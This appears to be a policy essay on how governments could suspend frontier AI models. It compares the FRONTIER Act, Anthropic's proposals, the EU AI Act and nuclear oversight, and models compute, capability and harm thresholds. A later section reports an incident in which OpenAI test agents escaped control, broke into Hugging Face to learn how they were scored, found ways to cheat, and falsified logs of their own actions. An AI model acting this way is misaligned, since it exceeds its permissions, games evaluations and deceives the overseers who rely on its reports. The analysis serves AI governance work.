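In *From Principles to Rules*, the main proposal for applying these arguments to AI, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend that governments start with broad principles, which leave more to regulators' discretion, and probably move toward specific rules over time. Their example of a principle is that frontier AI systems should be safe and secure, and their example of a rule is that developers must test for dangerous capabilities by following a particular protocol. They think specific rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but can go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking.

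In the first stage, governments would require developers to follow the principles, make sure that regulators and third parties closely watched how they did so, and urgently build up regulators' capacity. Some requirements could be rules from the beginning. Schuett and colleagues apply their framework to nine safety practices, including model evaluations, the security of model weights and the monitoring of misuse. They stress that the right level of detail can differ between requirements and change over time.

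Reporting duties look like good candidates for early rules, because a regulator can check whether a developer met New York's 72-hour deadline without a mature science of AI safety. A rule for whether a developer's safeguards are adequate is much harder to write, so that requirement would more naturally start as a principle.

Schuett and colleagues base their recommendations on seven assumptions:

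- People understand the risks of frontier AI poorly, and the risks change quickly.
- Many safety practices are still new.
- Developers are in the best position to invent better ones.
- Developers' incentives don't match the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and limited access to information.
- Regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules.
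- Developers can cope with uncertainty about regulation.

They say that anyone who disputes these assumptions might prefer more rules. The last one seems safe for companies that can afford to train frontier models. The assumption about regulators' judgment is more doubtful. A regulator that knows too little to write a test would still have to decide whether the developer's own tests were good enough, using information that comes largely from the developer. This is possible, just as a teacher can find a mistake in a student's proof without being able to write a better one, but a frontier developer has an incentive to hide the weaknesses in its tests.

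Oversight and capacity matter so much to the proposal because a government that adopted the principles but put off the other two would have vague duties and nobody able to tell when a developer had broken them. Smith, who has the same worry, wrote in January 2024 that expertise in machine learning was concentrated in companies and universities and that the federal government lacked it. He wanted a licensing body to have its own technical staff and enough money and computing power to run experiments.

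*From Principles to Rules* is about what developers must do, so applying it to the loss of a license requires a further inference. In the first stage, when duties are only principles, someone has to judge whether a developer has breached one, so a breach can't trigger suspension automatically. Regulators would therefore have discretion over suspension at that stage. They could introduce an automatic trigger for each requirement once they had a test for it that they trusted.

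Smith's case for discretion rests more on the regulator's need to react quickly to unexpected developments, in a "bold and flexible manner". If a regulator bound by a fixed list of triggers discovered a new danger, it would have to wait for lawmakers to add it to the list. With a broad power to suspend, it could act the same day, and it could lift the suspension as soon as the developer fixed the problem, without waiting for a set period to run out. A broad power does not guarantee speed, however, because an official who is free to act immediately is also free to take three months to decide.

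### Limits on arbitrary power

A regulator that can suspend a license for "unreasonable risk" could also use that power to punish a company that has annoyed the government, or to spare one with friends there. The export-control order that forced Anthropic to withdraw a model in June 2026 has made this worry much more concrete.

Supporters of discretion answer that the law can control how officials use it. Shavell considers three controls: limiting the scope of the discretion, paying adjudicators according to their decisions, and allowing appeals. Payment looks unsuitable here because a bonus for either suspension or restraint would encourage too much of it. The other two are easy to write into a licensing law. For instance, Congress could let the regulator suspend one model for up to 30 days and require a hearing before any longer suspension.

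Written reasons and published methods would make appeals more useful. In a 1983 case about car safety, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, the Supreme Court held that an agency must explain its decision and show a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made. A regulator that suspended one developer and spared another with the same test results would have trouble meeting that requirement. If the regulator had published its testing methods in advance, a court could also check whether it had followed them.

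However, published methods can limit a regulator's discretion. Kaplow observes that if everyone expects an adjudicator to rely on a particular government study, the law works almost as if it were a rule based on that study. The more closely a regulator ties itself to published tests, the easier its decisions are to predict, but the less it can do about a danger the tests don't cover. Precedents have a similar effect because each decision settles part of the law for the next case. With only a few suspensions in a decade, there would be few precedents, so developers would have to rely mostly on whatever the regulator had published.

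Judicial review is also weakest on the questions that would matter most. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court said that judges should defer most to an agency when it makes predictions at the frontiers of science. Whether a new model could help someone build a weapon is such a prediction. The regulator might also have to keep its full reasons secret, since a detailed account of what the model can do could help people misuse it. And a developer that needs the same regulator's approval for its next model may decide not to sue, or may give in to an informal threat, leaving no order for a court to review.

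Finally, court review mostly protects developers from a regulator that does too much. If the regulator decides to leave a dangerous model running, people at risk from it usually can't get a court to intervene. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they can't review an agency's refusal to take enforcement action. Congress can overcome that presumption by setting guidelines for when the agency must act. A licensing law could include such guidelines and require written reasons for decisions not to suspend, but each guideline would reduce the regulator's discretion.

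## Proposals that combine fixed thresholds with judgment

Taking away a developer's permission to run a model involves three steps: starting a review of the model, suspending the permission, and providing a way to restore it later. Lawmakers can make each step automatic or leave it to an official, which gives eight possible designs. Six of them combine automatic and discretionary steps. In one of these, every serious incident would start a review, the regulator would decide whether to suspend, and each suspension would end after 60 days unless the regulator renewed it.

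Whether each step is automatic or discretionary determines what happens if officials do nothing. If reviews start automatically, officials can't ignore a warning. Automatic suspension stops the model until someone restarts it, while automatic restoration restarts it unless someone extends the suspension.

### The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, is the most detailed mixed design in Congress. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026, with five cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The sponsors have since revised the bill, and the details here come from the July text.

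The July text would not license developers. But the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model, which would affect a developer in much the same way as suspending a license for that model. The Secretary would first have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk". A risk is catastrophic if the model could foreseeably contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve at least one of the following:

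- The model gives someone help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that isn't publicly available.
- Without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

These numbers can't work as a fully automatic trigger, because the harm doesn't have to have happened yet and someone has to forecast it. The bill defines "imminent" only as "present or impending" and gives no minimum probability, so the Secretary decides whether the harm is likely enough and close enough. Suppose testers think there is a 1 in 200 chance that a model will help someone kill 10,000 people this year, which is 200 times the threshold. One Secretary might call that an impending risk, and another might call it remote speculation.

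The threshold also excludes smaller disasters. In the July 2026 escape, OpenAI's models evaded their developer's control and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Secretary would still have needed to show a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage before stopping them. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the complaint that thresholds of this kind are too high and uses the Hugging Face incident as an example.

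The bill has a second gap, between ordinary and imminent risk. Its ordinary test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model could fail that test without posing an imminent risk, and the Secretary would then have no emergency power over it.

### Starting a review

The bill would require the largest developers to retain a licensed auditor, which it calls an independent verification organization. This requirement would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. If the auditor determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary as soon as practicable and within 72 hours.

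The referral is mandatory, but the 72 hours start only when the auditor has reached its conclusion. The Secretary must then consider an emergency order, but may decide against one without giving a reason. The Secretary could also suspend the models of smaller frontier developers, but these developers aren't required to have an auditor of this kind, so the Secretary would have to rely on other sources, such as incident reports.

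The bill comes closest to a presumptive trigger in its rules for auditors, and it has no comparable rule for developers. The Commerce Department would have to write regulations listing the findings that require it to revoke an auditor's license. One is that a model the auditor verified turns out not to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The auditor would then lose its license unless it could show that it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer failed to make it. This would give auditors a strong reason to report problems, though it may also encourage them to recommend every fix they can think of.

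### The Secretary's order and its clock

An emergency order has two stages. The Secretary can issue a provisional order after only a preliminary determination of imminent risk. Normally the developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem and be heard. The Secretary can skip these steps if the danger is too close, but must explain why in writing.

A final order requires a full written finding that gives the facts and the main reasons. Under the July text, if the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, the finding must include a technical assessment that applies them. A Secretary who has published no methods doesn't have to prepare an assessment. The Secretary must also consult the new Under Secretary for AI Security, but can overrule that official.

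Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on day 0 and the developer takes as long as it can to ask for a hearing:

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The provisional order takes effect |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request an expedited hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to hold the hearing and decide |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses, unless the Secretary has issued a final order |
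| 134 | A final order issued on day 44 lapses, unless the Secretary has renewed it |

The Secretary can't issue a final order until the hearing is decided, which in this case leaves only about five days. A provisional order lapses on day 45 or seven days after the hearing decision, whichever comes first, so a developer can shorten the suspension by asking for a hearing sooner. If it asks on day 1, the decision is due by day 31 and the order lapses by day 38. If it never asks, the Secretary can issue a final order once the ten days have passed.

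A Secretary who misses the deadline can't serve the same order again, because a second provisional order against the same activity requires materially different facts. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but every renewal requires a new finding based on current facts.

A suspension therefore requires a decision but lapses automatically. To keep a model off for a full year, the Secretary would have to issue a provisional order, issue a final order and then renew the final order three times, which makes five decisions. If the Secretary did nothing, the model could run. Under Aguirre's metered license, by contrast, a model stops when the regulator does nothing.

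The automatic lapse may matter less than it seems, because the bill also lets an order be lifted early. Each order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once the developer meets them or the imminent risk has passed. The developer can apply for this at any time and must get an answer within 14 days. So if everyone does their job, a safe model comes back before the order lapses. The lapse still protects a developer from a Secretary who refuses to admit that the danger is over, but it also releases a dangerous model if the Secretary gives in to pressure or fails to renew the order in time.

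Except on constitutional grounds, a developer couldn't challenge a provisional order in court until the Secretary had issued a final one. Until then, it would have only the expedited hearing, run by the Secretary or a hearing officer the Secretary chose, though the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order. The federal district court in Washington could overturn the final order if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

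### What an order would cover

An order could be much narrower than a complete shutdown. The Secretary could restrict particular users, purposes or ways of accessing the model, or allow it to run only with certain safeguards. In the earlier example of a hacking model that only hospitals and banks use, the Secretary could let them keep using it and block everyone else.

The drafters also tried to block obvious ways to evade an order. Unless the order provides otherwise, it covers versions of the model made by fine-tuning, compressing or merging it. It also covers any later model trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs, weights or internal representations. Without that clause, a developer could train a new model to imitate the suspended one and release it under another name.

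Under the clause on later models, an order against one model could also block a later model that the developer trained on its answers, even if the later model doesn't have the dangerous ability. The Secretary could write an exception. The clause doesn't cover imitations that the developer finished before the order arrived, so the Secretary would have to name those separately. An order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. It wouldn't bind a stranger who had downloaded the weights earlier and was running them independently.

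The maximum fine for violating an order would be $10 million per violation per day, ten times the minimum daily fine in the 2025 Hawley–Blumenthal bill. Willful violators could also face up to ten years in prison.

Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to block any other attempt. This would prevent agencies from using laws written for other purposes, as the administration did with export controls in June 2026. However, the limit depends on the official's reason for acting, so an agency that restricted a model on foreign-policy grounds, or because of a serious but more distant risk, could argue that Section 8 didn't apply.

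House committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). If the FRONTIER Act hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Anthropic's framework of June 2026

Anthropic (2026) proposed a different way to combine fixed conditions with judgment in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June. The framework is a list of policy recommendations, and on the power to block models it sets out several options that lawmakers could mix. In one of them, which Anthropic calls "cabined discretion", a government agency couldn't act on its own assessment of a model's risk. It could act only if one of four violations had occurred:

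1. The developer hadn't completed and published the required safety reports or independent evaluation.
2. The evaluator wasn't independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator didn't have enough time or access to do the job properly.
4. The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that the company's models, as deployed, posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite their safeguards.

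After a violation, the agency could seek fines or stop the developer from deploying further models until it fixed the problem. In extreme cases, it could seek limits on models already in use. The list limits when the agency may act but never requires it to, so none of the four is an automatic trigger.

The first violation would be easy to check, because it depends only on whether a report was published. The next two require some judgment about the evaluator. The fourth requires a judgment about danger, but the developer or its evaluator makes it, and the agency can only respond. If the agency's own testers found that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and both the developer and its evaluator disagreed, the agency could not act under the fourth violation and would have to find fault with the evaluation instead.

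This would protect developers well against an official with a grudge, since an official can't easily invent a missing report. It would also make the choice of evaluator critical. Anthropic recognizes that companies might look for a lenient one, and suggests that the government rate evaluators and perhaps assign the best ones at random. It also wants the government to eventually be able to evaluate models itself. Counting a government evaluator's findings under the fourth item would remove most of the problem, but it would also restore much of the discretion the list is meant to limit.

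Another option in the framework is court enforcement, under which the agency would have to sue to obtain any remedy. For imminent catastrophic risks, Anthropic suggested either a fast-tracked lawsuit or a provisional remedy that would expire after a set period if a court didn't uphold it. The provisional remedy resembles the FRONTIER Act's provisional order.

### Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026

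In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft used the court option. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commerce Department itself would have to petition a federal court and make the case for blocking a model. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours, as in the FRONTIER Act.

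The harm threshold reported in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) was also nearly the same, and the risk again had to be imminent. But under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could stop the model and a court would later check whether the decision was reasonable, while under Anthropic's draft the model would keep running until the department persuaded a judge to stop it.

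Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft would make a dangerous model very hard to block. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that an order might cause to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model running. His objection may slightly overstate the imbalance, because the department would already have had to prove an imminent catastrophe. But if a judge doubted that proof, the draft would still direct the judge to consider only the harm from issuing an order.

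Charlie Bullock of LawAI criticized the draft for letting evaluators certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act requires them to have a license. He expected evaluators to compete by offering companies the cheapest and least bothersome audits. This also matters for blocking a model because, as Mowshowitz points out, the evaluator would probably be the government's only source of information inside the company. A lenient evaluator wouldn't send the 72-hour warning, and the department might not know it had any reason to go to court.

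Hashim also thought Anthropic's draft too rigid, since the department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. The draft would also override some state laws, as would the FRONTIER Act. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* says the Act is aimed at laws such as those in California, New York and Illinois. Anthropic's draft would go further by stopping state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. With the states restricted and the department unable to write standards, only Congress could tighten the rules. Hashim did think some parts of the draft were better than the FRONTIER Act, including those on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

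Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz that the draft turned the June framework into legislative language and didn't contain everything the company wanted. He defended a meaningful role for courts, arguing that the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse, but agreed that the bar couldn't be so high that the government never used the power when it was needed. He said the harm threshold came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider it. He also promised to revise the wording on state laws and said he wanted to make clear that states could still regulate a company's ability to shut down its models.

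Cimino compared the court petition to one in the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which lets the Labor Secretary ask a federal court to stop an imminently dangerous workplace practice. The court can grant a short restraining order before it hears from the employer. Mowshowitz replied that a workplace accident is an ordinary danger, while some AI failures would be permanent, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards. If judges would reliably grant an order within hours, the two approaches would differ less than they appear to. The requirement that judges decide every question without deference makes that less likely, because a judge can't quickly form an independent view of what an unfamiliar model can do.

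Anthropic does not appear to have published a revised bill, but in November Amodei published a set of principles for AI legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists five: risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators with employee-like access, a limit on how fast AI systems improve themselves, and pacing the frontier. Evaluators with such access would at least reduce the risk that the government never learns of a problem.

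### Other powers to stop a model

Representative Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, which is still a bill, would fit badly with the FRONTIER Act because it gives the emergency power to Homeland Security instead of Commerce. If Congress wanted both, it would have to write an explicit exception to Section 8. The shutdown ability that Lieu's bill requires would still be useful, since a Commerce order would do little if a developer couldn't carry it out.

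Under the unpublished Senate draft of September 2026, as under the FRONTIER Act, the government would block a model first and the company would go to court afterwards.

Under the European Union's AI Act, which is already in force, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer can present evidence that it doesn't. The presumption leads to extra safety duties but doesn't affect permission to sell the model.

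The European Commission has discretion over whether to restrict a model. It can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, and can then ask the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before making a request, the Commission may hold talks with the developer. If the developer offers adequate commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. A developer that refuses a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act sets no expiry date for restrictions. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on August 2, 2026, and it does not appear to have used them to restrict or recall one.

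### A working presumptive trigger in nuclear power

None of these laws and bills makes suspension the default once a developer crosses a fixed threshold. American nuclear regulation comes closer. Since 2000, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses power plants, has used a table called the Action Matrix to decide how to respond to a plant's safety record.

Each reactor gets a color for every performance indicator and significant inspection finding: green, white, yellow or red, in order of increasing concern. One indicator is the number of unplanned emergency shutdowns. More than 3 in 7,000 hours of operation turns it white, more than 6 turns it yellow and more than 25 turns it red. The colors together place the plant in one of five columns, and each column prescribes a response:

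1. If everything is green, the plant gets only the normal inspections.
2. One or two white results usually bring an extra inspection into the causes.
3. A yellow result, or several white ones in the same area of safety, brings a broader inspection.
4. A red result, or repeated problems, brings an extensive inspection and possibly formal orders.
5. If performance is unacceptable, the NRC doesn't allow the plant to run.

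If NRC staff think the prescribed response doesn't fit, they can choose a stricter or more lenient one, but they must record their reasons and get approval from the agency's most senior staff official. In 2005, for example, the NRC approved closer oversight of the Indian Point plant near New York City than its color ratings required, after contaminated water leaked from a spent fuel pool.

The nuclear arrangement requires paperwork from whoever wants to depart from the default, while the FRONTIER Act requires it from whoever wants to suspend. A Commerce Secretary who issues an order has to give reasons, notify Congress within three days and be ready to defend the order at a hearing, but one who ignores an auditor's warning doesn't have to write anything. If officials tend to avoid trouble, the nuclear arrangement encourages them to act and the FRONTIER Act discourages them.

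However, the matrix is a presumptive trigger for inspections, and the NRC keeps its discretion over shutdowns. A plant enters the fifth column only if the NRC judges that it no longer has reasonable assurance that the company will run the plant safely, however many white or red results the plant has. The NRC also has decades of operating data and oversees more than 90 reactors that use similar technology, while an AI regulator would oversee a few developers whose models change every few months. Even with the NRC's advantages, plant operators have some room to manage their scores.

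The proposals and existing systems compare as follows:

| Proposal or system | Starting a review | Suspending | Restoring | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Mandatory referral by the auditor; otherwise discretionary | Discretionary | Automatic after 45 or 90 days, unless the Secretary acts | Bill, since revised |
| Anthropic's framework, listed-violations option | Discretionary | Discretionary, but only after a listed violation | When the developer corrects the violation | Company proposal |
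| Anthropic's draft bill | Mandatory report by the evaluator | A court decides, if Commerce petitions | Presumably the court decides | Draft, revision promised |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Discretionary | Discretionary | Presumably discretionary | Bill |
| Senate draft | Discretionary | Discretionary | Court challenge | No text, talks stalled |
| EU AI Act | Discretionary, sometimes after a scientific alert | Discretionary | Discretionary | In force |
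| Nuclear Action Matrix | Presumptive | Discretionary | Discretionary | In use since 2000 |

In every row, an agency or a court has discretion over whether to suspend. The drafters put most of their fixed conditions at the beginning of the process, to make sure a warning reaches the government, or at the end, to make sure a suspension doesn't last forever.

### How much discretion to allow

Economists have studied when a mixture like this is better than either extreme. Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005), in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, consider a central bank that knows more about the economy than the public does but is tempted to allow too much inflation. A rigid rule would prevent the bank from using its knowledge, while complete freedom would let it allow too much inflation. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, the best arrangement is a legal ceiling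 on inflation, below which the bank can do as it likes. The stronger the temptation, the lower the ceiling should be, and if the temptation is strong enough, the bank should have no discretion.

A regulator that is reluctant to suspend a popular model has a similar problem. Suppose that a model has crossed a threshold and the regulator must decide how long it may keep running while the developer repairs it. The right answer is 0, 10, 20 or 30 days, each equally likely, and only the regulator can tell which. But the regulator always allows too long, by either 10 or 20 days. The table shows how far the result is from the right answer on average:

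| Rule | Regulator allows 10 days too many | Regulator allows 20 days too many |
|---|---|---|
| Full discretion | 10 days off | 20 days off |
| Always 15 days | 10 days off | 10 days off |
| Discretion up to 20 days | 7.5 days off | 10 days off |

With the smaller bias, a 20-day limit is better than both full discretion and a fixed period, because the regulator still stops the most dangerous models sooner than the others and the limit prevents the worst delays. With the larger bias, the regulator always uses all 20 days, so the limit works like a fixed period, and no other limit does better than a well-chosen fixed period.

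The result depends on knowing the direction of the regulator's bias. The central bank in the model is tempted only toward more inflation, so one limit is enough. A licensing regulator might wait too long with a popular developer and act too harshly against one that had annoyed the president. That would require two limits, one on how long officials may leave a dangerous model running and another on how long they may keep a model suspended.

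The U.S. House of Representatives bill has only the second, in its 45-day and 90-day terms. Congress could add the first without making suspension fully automatic. For example, once an auditor refers a model, the Secretary could have seven days to suspend it or give Congress written reasons for leaving it running. If the Secretary did neither, the model would be suspended automatically.

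## Whether a trigger can track the danger

A fixed threshold is useful only if the models that cross it are more dangerous than the models that don't. This matters even when crossing it only starts a review, because officials who get many pointless warnings will stop taking them seriously.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a real case for testing the thresholds. During a hacking test at OpenAI, about 1,200 AI agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own) found a forbidden way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Its main purpose seems to have been to find out how OpenAI scored the test, so that the agents could cheat on it. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit evaluator that sent staff to work inside OpenAI for the investigation.

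### Compute thresholds

The European Union's threshold for presuming systemic risk is 10^25 training operations. The FRONTIER Act uses 10^26, as do the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. Neither number measures danger directly. More computing power has generally made models more capable, and more capable models can do more harm, but both relationships are only approximate. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls training compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk, though developers can measure it easily and forecast it before training begins. The paper recommends using compute only as a first filter to identify models that need closer scrutiny, not to decide whether a developer may go ahead.

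A compute threshold would probably have treated the two models involved in the break-in alike, because they were of comparable scale. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. That split partly depends on how many copies of each model OpenAI was running, but OpenAI's technical report also attributes the attack mainly to the research model. OpenAI had trained that model to be unusually persistent and to work with other agents, and a compute threshold measures neither trait.

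Compute thresholds also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take only 1.25 × 10^25 in two years, so a model with that ability could fall below a 10^26 threshold. Meanwhile, ordinary models are trained with more and more computing power. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above the European threshold.

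According to Rep. Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act would let the new Under Secretary for AI Security raise the compute threshold by regulation. Raising it would exclude large but ordinary models, but covering small models that have become dangerous would require lowering it. The bill counts the operations used in later substantial modifications of a model. But a developer can also make a finished model more capable by letting it work longer on each problem or by running many copies together, and neither adds to the training total.

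If lawmakers used either number as a ground for suspension, it would shut down nearly every new flagship model, safe or not.

### Capability thresholds and estimates of risk

Koessler and colleagues consider capabilities a better proxy for risk than compute, and easier to assess than risk itself. They think capability thresholds can be the key trigger for extra safety measures, including fast responses such as a pause.

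But risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how skilled they are and how well society has prepared. These things change while the threshold stays the same. A given level of hacking ability becomes less dangerous once companies fix the weaknesses it can exploit, and more dangerous if criminal groups learn to use it.

A more direct approach would be a risk threshold, which limits the likelihood and severity of harm. Under American aviation guidance, for example, failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. Lawmakers could try to write a similar threshold for AI.

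Suppose a model is allowed to add at most 1 percentage point a year to the chance of a successful biological attack. If 10 groups a year would attempt one, the model must not raise each group's chance of success by more than about 0.1 percentage points. Testers could then look for the level of biological skill at which a model gives that much help. But if 100 groups would try, the limit for each group should be ten times lower. The government may have intelligence about the groups, while the developer knows more about the model, so neither can easily do the calculation alone.

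Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds. They think that, for now, estimates of AI risk should inform decisions but not determine them, partly because there have been few past incidents to learn from. Agreeing on an acceptable level of risk would also be hard. In a survey they cite, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

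They suggest that crossing a risk threshold could require the company to notify a regulator or run more tests. That fits an automatic review much better than an automatic suspension. They add that even capability thresholds might inform the most important decisions without determining them.

### How reliable the tests are

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards, although it had "not yet determined" that the model needed them. It had been able to rule out that need for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Under its policy, the company had to apply the stricter safeguards if a model had reached the threshold for them, or if the company couldn't yet show that the model was far enough below it. The tests could therefore have three results (above, below or unclear), and Anthropic treated an unclear result as if the model were above the threshold.

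A licensing law could also act on an unclear result, but a mistaken suspension would do more harm than unnecessary safeguards. The ASL-3 safeguards consisted of more than 100 security controls and filters that blocked a narrow class of answers about weapons. They moderately increased the cost of running the model, but customers could keep using it. If an unclear result led to suspension, customers would lose the model. But a law that required proof that a model had crossed the threshold would not have suspended Opus 4, whether or not the model was dangerous. Unclear results may also become more common, as Anthropic's later trouble with its research-automation threshold suggests.

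The best evidence from 2026 concerns ExploitGym, the hacking test that OpenAI was running in July. In each task, an agent must break into a piece of software through a specified weakness. METR reports that the test's creators estimate about 30–40% of the targets are impossible to break into that way. A model could therefore score at most about 60–70% without cheating. A law that suspended any model scoring above 80% would never apply to a model that didn't cheat, however good it was at hacking.

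However, a cheating model could exceed 80%. Within hours of setting up their main message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks. METR believes OpenAI's scoring system would have accepted those answers. The agents held back because they wrongly believed the system would also check how they had found the answers.

Some agents also falsified the records of their own actions. METR found this in about 7% of the roughly 1,300 records it examined, which came mostly from agents that had used the message board. Every case it found was a small trial, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. The records were so long that METR had to use other AI agents to read most of them, and those agents made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time. A regulator checking a disputed test score would face similar problems.

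ExploitGym also scores each agent separately. METR concluded that agents working together reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even if it ran for a long time. For instance, some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks to get information for the others. METR found it hard to say how much the cooperation helped.

Capability testing may still be workable despite the flaws in this test. OpenAI wasn't using ExploitGym to enforce a law, and a government laboratory could remove the impossible tasks, check for cheating and test groups of agents. The laboratory would also have to decide which safeguards to leave on during testing. OpenAI had turned some off to measure the models' full hacking ability. That is the right measure if a thief might copy the model and remove its safeguards, but it overstates what an ordinary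 customer can do.

### False alarms and misses

An automatic trigger can suspend more safe models than dangerous ones, even if it relies on a fairly good test. Suppose that 5 of 100 models are dangerous, and that the test detects 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. The trigger would suspend 4 dangerous models and 9.5 safe ones, so about 30% of its suspensions would be correct.

Now suppose a regulator reviews every flagged model before suspending it. The regulator clears half of the false alarms but also clears one of the dangerous models.

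| | Automatic trigger | Regulator's review |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models suspended | 4 | 3 |
| Safe models suspended (false alarms) | 9.5 | 4.75 |
| Dangerous models left running (misses) | 1 | 2 |

The review prevents 4.75 false alarms for each additional miss, so the trigger is better if a miss does more than 4.75 times as much harm as a false alarm. For example, if wrongly suspending a model costs society $200 million, the trigger is better when leaving a dangerous model running has an expected cost above $950 million. A model with a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage would meet that condition.

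The answer depends heavily on how many models are dangerous. The next table assumes that the regulator always clears half of the false alarms and a quarter of the dangerous models that the test flags.

| Dangerous models per 100 | False alarms prevented by review | Extra misses from review | Trigger is better if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.95 | 0.2 | 24.75 false alarms |
| 5 | 4.75 | 1 | 4.75 false alarms |
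| 20 | 4 | 4 | 1 false alarm |

If dangerous models are rare, most flagged models are safe and a review is valuable. The argument for automatic suspension gets stronger as dangerous models become more common or the test becomes more accurate. With 5 dangerous models, if the test wrongly flagged 2% of the safe ones, the review would prevent 0.95 false alarms, and the trigger would be better even if a miss did no more harm than a false alarm.

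The tests' real error rates would be hard to measure, because a dangerous model that passes may do no visible harm for years. Lawmakers would have to set the threshold without knowing them. Koessler and colleagues treat the balance between false alarms and missed dangers as a value judgment, in which people who worry more about harm will prefer a stricter threshold.

A law could also use two thresholds, as many industries do to manage risk. A very high score, which few safe models would reach, could trigger automatic suspension, and a middling score could trigger a review by the regulator. Most false alarms would presumably fall in the middle range, where the regulator could clear them.

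### Harm thresholds

A harm threshold is the closest of the four to what lawmakers want to prevent. It also stays meaningful over time, since 50 deaths will be as serious in ten years as now, though inflation will gradually lower the real value of a $1 billion limit.

The main problem with a trigger based on actual harm is that it suspends the model only after the disaster. Extending it to threatened harm brings back the difficulty of estimating risk. A threshold for actual harm also makes suspension depend on luck. If a model attacks a hospital's computers and the staff cut the connection an hour before anyone would have died, the death count is zero, but the model is just as dangerous as if they had been too late.

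Someone must also decide whether the model caused the harm. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking whether the harm would have happened without the model, and usually counting only the risk that AI adds. But they note that the right comparison is often unclear. If it includes competitors' models, each developer could defend a dangerous model by pointing out that criminals could have used someone else's.

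State laws already rely on harm to define which incidents developers must report. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the California, New York and Illinois laws require actual harm in their definitions of a critical safety incident, but the draft Great American AI Act does not. A regulator that hears only about incidents that caused harm won't learn much from near misses.

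### Incident counts

The main advantage of an incident count is that it can include near misses, which happen more often than disasters and can give an earlier warning. But a simple count gives a leaked test file the same weight as an attack on another company, and it rises with the amount of work a developer does.

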